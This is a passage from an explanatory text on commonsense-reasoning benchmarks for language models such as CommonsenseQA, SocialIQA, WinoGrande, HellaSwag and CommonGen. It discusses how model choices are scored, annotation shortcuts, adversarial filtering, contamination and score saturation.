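|---|---|---|
| Questions in the original paper | 12,247 | 37,588 |
| Options per question | 5 | 3 |
| Chance level | 20% | 33.3% |
| Human baseline | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Best model at release (BERT-large) | 55.9% | 64.5% |
| Share of the gap between chance and people that the model covered | 52% | 61% |

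BERT-large scored almost nine points higher on SocialIQA, but most of that difference may come from having fewer options to guess among. If it knew some of the answers on CommonsenseQA and guessed the rest at random, its score of 55.9% with five options means it knew about 45% of the answers, and it would have scored about 63% with three options. BERT-large still does better on SocialIQA in the last row, mainly because people also scored lower on that test, so the model needed fewer points to match them.

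Both human baselines are less reliable than they look. For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues used 100 questions and took the majority answer of five workers, which usually gives a higher score than a typical individual gets. With so few questions, the figure could easily be six points too high or too low. For SocialIQA, Sap and colleagues used 900 questions from the test set and three new workers, so their estimate is more precise.

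For both CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, the researchers trained BERT-large on thousands of questions from the benchmark before testing it. They plotted its accuracy against the number of training questions to see whether more training would close the gap with human accuracy. Talmor and colleagues expected about 75% on CommonsenseQA after 100,000 questions, and Sap and colleagues estimated that BERT-large would need nearly a million to get above 80% on SocialIQA.

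### How a model's choice becomes a score

BERT-large answered through a small extra component that the researchers trained on the benchmark. The component scored the question paired with each option, and the highest-scoring option counted as the answer. Testers now usually give language models the questions without such training, sometimes with a few solved examples in the prompt. Because these models predict the next token, testers need a way to turn their predictions into a choice, and two methods are common.

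#### Scoring the text of each option

In cloze scoring, the tester puts the question in the prompt, adds one option after it, and records how probable the model finds that option's text. The tester repeats this for every option. The probability of a piece of text is a product of many numbers below 1, so testers take logarithms and add them up. For an option a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and a question q, the log-probability is

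log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + log P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) + …

The result is negative, and numbers closer to zero mean more probable text. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) mentions the advantage that the order of the options cannot matter, because the model sees each option separately.

The drawback is that every additional token lowers the total, so short options have an unfair advantage. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which means dividing the total by the number of tokens or characters. This can change the winner. Suppose the question is what to do with milk that has been in the fridge for a month, and the model assigns these (invented) probabilities:

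| Option | Probability of each token | Product | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drink it | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.50 |
| smell it first | 0.05, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −1.30 |
| water the plants with it | 0.01, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.0009 | −7.01 | −1.40 |

The model's probabilities are the same under both scoring methods, but it gives the wrong answer, "drink it", when scored by the sum and the right answer, "smell it first", when scored by the average.

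The average is biased too, towards options that become easy to predict after the first few words, which is why "Water the plants with it" moves from a distant third place to second. If the model had given "water" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, this option would have won with an average of −1.26, even though the model would still have found "smell it first" eleven times as probable. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) explains that the sums correspond to a real probability distribution over the options (here about 71%, 28% and 1%), while the average is a rule of thumb with no such interpretation. Testers still use the average because the sums' bias towards short options is usually worse. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) scored 23 models on SocialIQA this way, accepting the method's known flaws in order to treat very different tests alike.

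Besides length, cloze scores are distorted by the fact that some phrases are common whatever the question is. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) lists among the problems of cloze scoring that it mixes up how likely a phrase is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of English. Different wordings of the same answer also compete with each other. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". A model that favors this answer divides the probability between the two words, and if only "computer" is among the options, the share that went to "PC" is lost. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) illustrates how this can make "puddle" score higher than the correct answer, "whirlpool bath".

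Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability without the question, a method called pointwise mutual information (PMI). In the milk example, suppose that after the bare prompt "Answer:" the model gives "drink it" a probability of 0.01 and "smell it first" a probability of 0.0005. The question then makes the first option 5 times as likely and the second 40 times as likely, so "smell it first" gets the higher score.

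No single correction is best for every test and model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, compared four versions on 15 models. It uses PMI for CommonsenseQA, where PMI was best for 8 of the models, and divides by the number of characters for SocialIQA, where that was best for 13.

#### Asking for a letter

The other method is closer to an ordinary exam: the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability after "Answer:". Each option is scored by a single token, so its length no longer matters, and the model can compare the options with one another. But the model has to match each letter to its option, and the order of the list can influence its choice.

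Asking a model to choose a letter and scoring the text of each option can give very different results for the same model. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models both ways without giving them any solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, the models averaged 69.4% with letters and 39.7% with text scoring. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text scoring.

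Lee and colleagues suggest that scoring the text suits tasks that resemble ordinary writing, which language models learn to predict, and that scoring the letters suits questions whose options need comparing. CommonsenseQA has many such questions. For example, where would you store a pillow case that is not in use? "Bedroom" is a reasonable answer, but "drawer" is a better one, and a model that sees the options one at a time cannot compare them. Part of the 30-point gap may also arise because Lee and colleagues divided scores by the number of tokens, which is not the correction that Gu and colleagues found best for CommonsenseQA.

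The best scoring method also depends on the model. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found that cloze scoring gave more useful results for small models, while scoring answer letters became competitive for larger ones. They also tested six small Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups, which differed in scoring method and several other choices, and the two set-ups ranked the models in largely opposite orders. A score of 70% on CommonsenseQA therefore means little unless the tester reports how they measured it.

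Neither method is available for many commercial models, because the companies that run them don't reveal the probabilities. Testers have to let the model write a reply and then extract the letter from it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the wording of the prompt and the extraction both add variation to the results. But this approach lets a reasoning model work through the question before it chooses a letter, which scoring the options directly does not.

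### What the tests ask for and what they give away

CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA require somewhat different kinds of implicit inference. A CommonsenseQA question usually states all the conditions, and the model has to supply general facts that connect them to one of five short phrases. For example, one question specifies an upright cup and a sunny day, and the model has to infer what these imply about the water. In SocialIQA, the model has to fill in part of a particular situation, such as why someone acted, what they must have done earlier or how someone else will react. The correct answer is seldom certain, but it is more likely than the other two.

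Both benchmarks use questions that identify what the model has to infer. Asking what Alex will want to do next makes it clear that Alex's next action matters, which people usually have to work out for themselves. A friend who walks into Alex's kitchen has to notice the mess, guess that Alex wants to clean it up, and perhaps find a mop, all without being asked a question. A good score on SocialIQA therefore shows that a model can draw an inference when asked, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

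The answer options help the model even more. To get the question about Alex right, the model only has to prefer "mop up" to tasting the food and running around in the mess, without coming up with the idea of mopping itself. This is a drawback of restricting the answers in advance, which, according to Biderman and colleagues, testers do to make marking easier.

A forced choice also hides how confident the model is in any of the options. If it rates all three answers to a SocialIQA question as implausible, the least implausible one still counts as its answer and earns full marks if it matches the gold label. The model also cannot reply that the answer depends on something the context leaves out, which is often the sensible response to a question about other people's feelings. Adding "none of the above" would help only when the model answers by picking a letter, because, as Gu and colleagues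 note, cloze scoring cannot handle such an option properly.

Neither test checks whether a model can revise a conclusion when it gets new information. Each SocialIQA context is fixed and leads to one conclusion. To find out whether a model treats "mop up" as a conclusion that new facts can overturn, a tester could add that the food landed among the pieces of a broken glass bowl and that Alex is barefoot. Most people would then expect Alex to want shoes or a brush before a mop.

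## Can a model pass these tests without common sense?

Hector Levesque designed the Winograd Schema Challenge so that a system couldn't pass it without common sense. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The word "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The system gets one of the two sentences, picked at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to.

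Pairing the sentences makes many tricks useless. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history co-written by some of the challenge's creators, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain that any clue outside the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is wrong for one of them. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun therefore gets half the questions right, no better than guessing.

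Levesque added rules against pairs in which the changed word gave away the answer. He excluded a pair about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. He also excluded a pair about a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining pairs seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

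Some researchers doubted from the start that the Winograd Schema Challenge would require common sense. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 that it would attract clever brute-force techniques that solved it without understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, but for several years nobody did. In a 2016 contest, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the challenge itself, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 Kocijan, who was a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5% by training a language model further on similar problems. By November another team had reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

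Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system can reason with common sense. They cite three explanations for the high scores: loose scoring, leftover patterns in the sentences, and test questions that leaked into the training text. In one schema with such a pattern, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a system can answer from word associations alone. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these obvious associations cannot explain a score of 90%. The rest must come from subtler patterns, leaked questions or real knowledge, and the score does not show how much comes from each.

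### Answering without the question

A shortcut is a surface cue that leads to the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Many shortcuts come from annotation artifacts, which are patterns that test writers leave in by accident. For example, wrong answers may be shorter or odder than right ones.

An answer-only baseline is a simple way to check whether the answer choices contain clues to the correct one. The tester hides the question and has the model choose among the answers alone. If there are no clues, the model should score at chance. On SocialIQA, BERT-large scored about 12 points above chance.

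Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran this check on four tests with Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scored the text of each option and divided the score by the text's length. One of the tests, PIQA, covers physical common sense. Each question describes a goal, such as making Halloween lanterns, and two ways to achieve it, only one of which works. In this example, the correct way is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande is a larger relative of the Winograd challenge.

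| Test | Chance | Answers only | With the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 points |
| SocialIQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.9 points |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 points |

On PIQA, Gopher got almost three quarters of the answers right without seeing the goal, and seeing it raised the score by only seven points. In the same kind of test on SocialIQA, Gopher was close to chance, while BERT-large did better than chance. This is probably because BERT-large was trained on SocialIQA questions and could learn what right answers tend to look like, while Gopher had no such training.

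Larger models also had higher answer-only scores. On HellaSwag, the smallest model in Gopher's family scored 25.8% without the passage, while Gopher scored 57.0%. So a larger model can score higher partly because it is better at spotting the answer that differs from the others. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend looking at how much seeing the question improves a model's score, instead of the raw score.

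An answer-only score can partly reflect real knowledge, though. One wrong ending in HellaSwag is advice to drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. A model can reject this without reading the passage, but it needs to know something about traffic lights to do so. It doesn't have to connect the answer to a particular situation, which commonsense reasoning requires in addition to knowing facts.

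### Filtering out the easy questions

Test designers responded by using models to find and remove the shortcuts. The method, adversarial filtering, first appeared in 2018 in a test called SWAG. Each SWAG question gives a caption from a video and four possible next captions, one of which is real. People who write wrong endings leave artifacts in them, so the designers had a language model write the wrong endings and then selected the ones that were hardest to detect:

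1. A language model writes a large number of wrong endings for each caption.
2. The designers split the questions at random into two parts and train classifiers on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifiers easily detect with machine-written ones that the classifiers find harder.
4. They repeat this with new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.
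5. People check the result and remove wrong endings that sound realistic.

People scored 88% on SWAG, and the best model scored under 60% until BERT reached 86.7%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT had mostly learned to recognize the style of the program that wrote the wrong endings. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings without the captions, and shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With no caption and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored with captions and unshuffled endings. The program that wrote the wrong endings was weak by 2019 standards, and when Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%.

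HellaSwag replaced SWAG, using a better language model to write the endings and BERT-large to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Filtering lowered BERT-large's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence WikiHow endings but only to 50% with three-sentence endings, because longer endings give the model writing them more chances to make mistakes. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences. People at first scored only 60% on the filtered video captions because some of the machine-written endings made sense, so workers replaced those endings over several rounds. In the final version, people scored 95.6% and BERT-large scored 47.3%.

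#### AFLite and WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) created *WinoGrande* to be a Winograd-style test with thousands of questions. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, so Sakaguchi's team paid crowd workers to write the sentence pairs. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and 53,000 passed a check by three other workers.

Some of the questions that passed still contained patterns that no individual worker would notice. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can solve both by matching words with similar connotations, "exciting" with "loves" and "dull" with "ignores". Levesque's pairing does not prevent this, since the word that changes is the clue.

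AFLite, the filtering algorithm for WinoGrande, removes such questions without anyone having to name the pattern. The researchers first trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, which they then threw away. They used it to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding. Then they repeated the following steps:

1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on the embeddings of a different random 10,000 questions, to predict the right answer.
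2. Have each classifier predict the answers to the questions it did not train on.
3. Give each question a score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.

For example, if 50 of the 64 classifiers had not trained on the monkey question and 40 of those 50 got it right, the question's score would be 0.8 and AFLite might remove it. AFLite stops when a round removes fewer than 500 questions or when too few are left to train on. It left 12,282 questions, on which people scored 94.0% and the best model scored 79.1%.

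AFLite filters each question separately, so it often removed one half of a pair and kept the other. About a third of the remaining questions have no twin. Levesque's guarantee no longer holds for those questions, and a crude rule such as picking the nearest noun could in principle score above chance on them.

### Is a harder test a better test?

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting questions on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. They accept that this filtering removes questions that are easy because of trivial artifacts. But it can also remove questions that are easy because the model has the skill being tested, so the test may stop covering that skill.

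Filtering also makes a test score a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose model A fails 100 of 1,000 everyday questions and model B fails 150. If the designers keep only the questions that A fails, A scores 0% on the resulting test. If B also fails 60 of those questions, it scores 40% and ranks above A, even though A would score 90% on the full pool and B 85%. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards researchers for building models that make different mistakes rather than fewer mistakes.

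Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that tests need filtering because people who write thousands of questions always accidentally repeat patterns that they cannot list afterwards, so an unfiltered test overestimates what models can do. Zellers and colleagues add that a test should change as models improve, and that researchers should consider a task solved only when nobody can build a new version that models fail.

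The HellaSwag results also count against part of the objection. If filtering had only collected mistakes specific to BERT-large, other models should have beaten it, but none of those that Zellers and colleagues tested did. An older model that had no part in the filtering scored 59% on SWAG and 33.3% on HellaSwag. So the filter seems to have found questions that were hard for the models of the time in general.

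Even with this reply, the scores do not show how often models would fail in everyday situations. BERT-large scored 47.3% on questions whose incorrect endings the designers had chosen to fool it, so it would not necessarily misjudge half of the ordinary events it read about. Such scores are useful for comparing models and seeing whether they improve. Filtering also removes only the shortcuts that the filtering model can find, so others may remain. Two years later, Gopher, a much stronger model, scored 57.0% on HellaSwag when given only the endings.

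### What was still wrong with HellaSwag

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label faults in all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. The model found ungrammatical passages in 39.7% of the questions and at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5%. It also judged that 21.1% had more than one good answer, which makes their gold labels questionable. Only 4.9% of the questions were of high quality throughout.

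The figure for nonsensical endings is uncertain. Two people later labelled 100 of the questions for Chizhov and colleagues, and they agreed about such faults only 40% of the time. They agreed about the grammar of the passages 78% of the time.

In a more telling experiment that did not depend on these labels, Chizhov and colleagues tested ten models with the full passage and with only the first words of the sentence that the endings complete. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The results were similar when they replaced the passage with "Lorem ipsum dolor...", a meaningless filler text. All ten models answered about 18% of the questions correctly without the passage.

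Chizhov and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the passage plays no decisive role for most questions. A model can pick the same ending from its style when it sees only the endings, and from the meaning of the passage when it can read it. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 62% without the passage and 84% with it. Most of its score was therefore available without the passage, but the passage let it answer more than half of the questions it had otherwise missed.

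Chizhov and colleagues then built a cleaned version, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with faulty grammar, nonsensical passages or disputed answers. They also removed questions whose endings differed a lot in length. One small model had scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it was not. Finally, they removed every question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the passage. This left 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original.

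Larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and smaller ones scored lower. Without the passage, the smaller models fell below chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the shortcuts are gone, because Chizhov and colleagues had used the same models to decide which questions to remove. Bowman and Dahl's objection applies here too. Models that had no part in the filtering would give a fairer test. Gevers and Daelemans found that GoldenSwag ranks models in much the same order as HellaSwag.

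### What happens when the wording changes

Another way to look for shortcuts is to reword the questions. People who understand why the trophy doesn't fit should be able to answer however the sentence is arranged. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the WinoGrande validation questions for *WinoWhat* so that the blank came at the end. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large" might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the item that is too large is the ___". Language models drafted the new sentences, and the researchers checked them all and corrected 433 by hand.

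All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the new version, by between 6 and 12 points. Llama 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B fell from 69% to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Gevers and colleagues interpret this as evidence that WinoGrande overestimates how well models reason.

Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because moving the blank also changed what the researchers measured. For the original questions, they put each candidate in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. These words are the same for both candidates, so their length and frequency don't affect the comparison. In WinoWhat nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves, which brings back cloze scoring's bias towards short and common words. Gevers and colleagues also suspect that the change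 in scoring contributed, but they consider the new measure better. Nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to reasoning until someone scores both versions the same way, for instance by listing both candidates and asking for a letter.

### Had the models seen the questions before?

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may remember an answer instead of working it out. The original Winograd sentences are the clearest case, since researchers have been quoting them online for years. Gevers and colleagues cite studies that found 58.2% of these sentences in RedPajama and about 30% in the Pile, two large public collections of training text.

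WinoGrande is much less contaminated. One study found 1.1% of its validation questions online, and OpenAI found about 0.9% of a sample in GPT-4's training data. Gevers and colleagues found 22 of the questions (1.7%) in RedPajama, all in academic papers that quoted them, and none in the Pile.

Memorization mostly does not explain the WinoWhat results. The Pythia models trained on the Pile, which does not contain the questions, but the largest still dropped from 63% on the original questions to 52% on the reworded ones. The first Llama models trained on RedPajama and did not do significantly better on the 22 leaked questions than on the others, though 22 questions are too few to reveal a moderate effect.

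Memorization may help models more on the original Winograd sentences than on WinoGrande. Rewording a sample of 100 Winograd sentences lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 22 points, from 88% to 66%. Rewording 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, lowered its accuracy by only 9 points.

Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination is not the main problem with HellaSwag, since the models often repeated the same wrong answer with and without the passage, while a model that had memorized the gold labels would repeat right answers. But most of this evidence concerns older or open models. Searches for exact copies also miss paraphrases, and developers may use test questions in later stages of training even if they keep them out of the initial training text. Outsiders cannot check the leading commercial models for contamination.

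### How the scores reached the ceiling

A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate models. CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande all reached saturation or came close within about four years of release.

| Test | Human baseline | Best model at release | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 88.9% | 55.9% (2018) | 89.4% (KEAR, 2021) |
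| SocialIQA | 84.4% | 64.5% (2019) | 83.2% (UNICORN, 2021) |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 47.3% (2019) | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| PIQA | about 95% | about 77% (2019) | 90.1% (UNICORN, 2021) |
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | 79.1% (2019) | 91.2% (UNICORN, 2021) |

The later scores come from different kinds of system. UNICORN, a model with 11 billion parameters, had trained on questions from the training sets of six commonsense tests, including HellaSwag. Microsoft's KEAR looked up relevant entries in ConceptNet, the source of CommonsenseQA's questions, before answering. GPT-4 saw only a few solved examples in its prompt, so its HellaSwag score is better evidence of general ability than UNICORN's 93.9%, although it scored only 87.5% on WinoGrande.

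Few people expected this to happen so quickly without special training. In 2021 Gopher was still 16 points behind people on HellaSwag and 34 behind on SocialIQA. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated from smaller models' scores and estimated that models would need at least 100 trillion parameters to match people on three of their four tests, far more than anyone could build. GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag about sixteen months later. The estimate assumed that developers would only make models bigger, but they also improved the training data and added instruction training.

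When models score near the ceiling, small differences between them mean little. WinoGrande's validation set has 1,267 questions, so a model that would get 90% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 88% to 92% by luck. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but that detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many questions. Faulty gold labels also distort scores, because a model that always gives the sensible answer will lose points on them.

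## What changes when a model must produce the answer itself?

CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and HellaSwag all have the model choose from given answers. People who ask a chatbot for help rarely supply a list that contains the right answer, so researchers also built generative tests, in which the model writes its own answer. These tests remove the clues in the wrong options but are harder to mark.

### Why choosing and producing can come apart

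*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Carl, who goes to a store desperate to find flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The model chooses between two explanations: the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The second is correct, and its mention of tortillas points the model back to what Carl wanted. A model that has to write the explanation itself gets no such cue and must infer that Carl's purpose matters. If it ignores that purpose, it could easily write that the cashier was rude, since rude cashiers frustrate all sorts of shoppers.

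A model can choose the right answer from a list even if it would usually write a wrong one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model asked what to do with month-old milk writes "drink it" 50% of the time, "smell it first" 20%, "throw it away" 15%, and something useless the other 15%. If a test offers only "smell it first", "water the plants with it" and "paint the fence with it", the model will probably choose correctly, because it gives the other two even lower probabilities. When it writes its own answer, that answer is sensible only 35% of the time.

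Producing an answer can also be easier than choosing one. A second model writes "throw it away" 60% of the time and "smell it first" 30%. Most people would accept either answer, so the model does well when it writes freely. But if a multiple-choice question lists both and the gold label is "smell it first", the model gets the question wrong. Whether choosing or producing is harder therefore depends on how plausible the wrong options are and how many answers would count as right.

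### CommonGen: a sentence from a handful of words

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) tests everyday knowledge by giving a model three to five common nouns and verbs, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and asking it to write one sentence that uses them all to describe an ordinary scene. A good answer is "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it." The list doesn't specify who throws the frisbee, so the model has to know that people throw frisbees and dogs catch them in their mouths.

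Lin and colleagues took the word lists from captions of photos and videos so that each list fits at least one real scene. A random list such as "apple", "fold" and "rope" might fit none. The dataset has 35,141 lists and 77,449 sentences. The training sentences are the captions themselves. For the 1,497 test lists of four or five words each, crowd workers wrote new sentences, partly because models might already have seen the captions. The workers also explained which everyday facts they had relied on.

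Lin and colleagues made sure that no two words in a test list appeared together in any training list. A model might see "apple", "basket" and "tree" in training and then have to write about picking pears. It must then treat pears as similar enough to apples for the same scene to make sense.

The models of the time often wrote sentences that were grammatical but made no sense, such as ones about a dog throwing a frisbee or someone massaging a table.

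#### Coverage and SPICE

The measures Lin and colleagues report include concept coverage and SPICE. Coverage is the percentage of the given words that appear in the model's sentence, in any grammatical form. It does not measure whether the sentence makes sense.

SPICE, a measure that researchers first designed for image captions, compares the content of the model's sentence with the content of sentences people wrote. A program breaks each sentence into simple facts, namely which things are present, what they are like and how they relate. SPICE is the F1 score over these facts, which combines precision (the share of the model's facts that also appear in the human sentences) and recall (the share of the human facts that appear in the model's sentence). If the model's sentence has c facts, the human sentences have r, and m of them match, then

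SPICE = 2m / (c + r).

Suppose the only human-written sentence is "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it." Slightly simplified, it contains five facts: man, dog, frisbee, man throws frisbee, and dog catches frisbee. Three possible answers would score as follows.

| Model's sentence | Coverage | Facts | Matches | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man throws a frisbee to his dog. | 75% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
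| A dog throws a frisbee and a man catches it. | 100% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| A girl throws and catches a frisbee near a dog. | 100% | 6 | 2 | 36% |

The absurd sentence has full coverage and a higher SPICE score than the sensible one about the girl, because it names the same things as the human sentence and only swaps their roles. The test set reduces this problem by including about five human sentences for each list, one of which may also mention a girl.

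Comparing each sentence with several human sentences also keeps SPICE scores low, even for people. If four human sentences contain 12 different facts, a fifth sentence whose five facts all match scores only 2 × 5 / (5 + 12) = 59%. On the current version of the test set, Lin and colleagues report a SPICE score of 52.43 for people and 28.86 for the best model, T5-Large. They calculated the human score by comparing each person's sentence with the others for the same list. People lost points because they described different scenes, not because their sentences made no sense.

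Dawson's *New Test Reveals AI Still Lacks Common Sense* (2020), a University of Southern California news release, reports an "accuracy rate" of 31.6% for the best model and 63.5% for people. These are almost certainly SPICE scores from an earlier version of the test set, not percentages of sentences that made sense.

SPICE still ranked the models of the time well. Five graduate students compared the plausibility of sentences from six models, and their ranking agreed closely with SPICE's (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Coverage was less informative. One model, designed to force the given words into its output, covered 94.5% of them, about the same as T5-Large, but the students ranked its sentence first in 3.2% of cases, compared with 26.8% for T5-Large.

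#### Does CommonGen still separate models?

Coverage probably stopped being a useful measure some time ago. T5-Large, trained on CommonGen's own examples, came within about four points of people, and newer models do not need this training. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) gave CommonGen's test word lists to language models that had not been trained on the task, mainly to check whether they could follow an instruction to use certain words. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 had little trouble writing a sentence with three given words. It did much worse when the instructions also fixed the sentence's length and the position of each word, but such instructions test counting more than common sense.

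SPICE is a poor way to compare strong models. Once models write sensible sentences almost every time, the score mostly reflects whether they describe the same scene as the crowd workers. A more detailed sentence can lose points, since every detail that the workers did not mention lowers precision. Judges could still compare the sentences directly, but this test shows little about a model that no longer makes errors such as having dogs throw frisbees.

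### The same stories, once to choose and once to write

CommonGen has no multiple-choice version, so it cannot show how much harder it is to write an answer than to choose one. Bhagavatula and colleagues created two tests that allow a closer comparison. Both require abduction, which is inference to the most plausible explanation. For example, a person who comes home to a messy house and remembers leaving a window open may conclude that a burglar got in.

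"Abductive Commonsense Reasoning" used the beginnings and endings of about 20,000 five-sentence stories. Crowd workers wrote explanations of what happened in between, and other workers changed up to five words of a good explanation to make it implausible. In the choosing test (aNLI), the model gets the beginning, the ending and two explanations, and picks the better one. In the writing test (aNLG), it gets only the beginning and the ending and writes an explanation, and crowd workers judge whether it explains what happened.

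| | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Score from guessing | 50% | about 0% |
| Best model | 68.9% (BERT) | 44.6% (GPT-2 with COMET) |
| People | 91.4% | 96.0% |
| Share of the gap between guessing and people that the model covered | 46% | 46% |

In raw points, the models trailed people by 51 points at writing and 23 points at choosing, and Bhagavatula and colleagues conclude that writing is significantly harder. But after an adjustment for guessing, shown in the last row, the models did equally well on the two tests. Much of the apparent difference arises because a model that understands nothing still gets half the choices right by guessing.

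The two percentages match partly by coincidence, though. The two tests used different models, and Bhagavatula and colleagues had made the choosing task harder through adversarial filtering, with BERT as the classifier. Before filtering, BERT scored over 88%, so ordinary wrong answers would have made choosing look far easier than writing.

People did slightly better at writing an explanation than at choosing one. One reason is that in about 22% of a sample of the multiple-choice items, the "wrong" explanation also made a coherent story and was only less likely than the right one. People writing their own explanation don't have to make this comparison, because any explanation that works is acceptable. BERT also had the most trouble with items where both explanations were plausible.

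### Counting what a hundred people would say

A question such as what people usually do before leaving for work has many right answers, and some are better than others. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) handles this by using the format of the American game show Family Feud. The researchers collected over 9,700 training questions from fan websites. For testing, they wrote 154 new questions, put each one to 100 people, and grouped answers that mean the same thing. For the question about work, 43 people mentioned showering or cleaning themselves and 30 mentioned breakfast. Smaller groups mentioned things like locking the door or saying goodbye.

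The model gives a ranked list of answers. Each answer earns as many points as there are people in the group it matches, and each group counts only once. The score is the model's points as a percentage of the most possible with that number of answers. A model that starts with "eat breakfast" gets 30 of a possible 43 points, or 70%, for its top answer. A model whose first two answers are "take a shower" and "have a wash" gets 43 of a possible 73 points, or 59%, because both answers fall into the same group.

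GPT-2's top answer scored 6.2% before training on the game-show questions and 36.4% after. The human score was 78.4%, which came from pooling the answers of 30 more people for each question and ranking them by frequency, so it represents a small group rather than a typical person.

ProtoQA also gives an example of reporting bias. Asked to name something around the house that people often replace, the human sample put light bulbs first, while the trained GPT-2 put dishes first. Boratko and colleagues suggest that people seldom talk about changing light bulbs, so the model had little to learn from. A multiple-choice version would have listed "light bulbs" as an option and might have hidden this gap.

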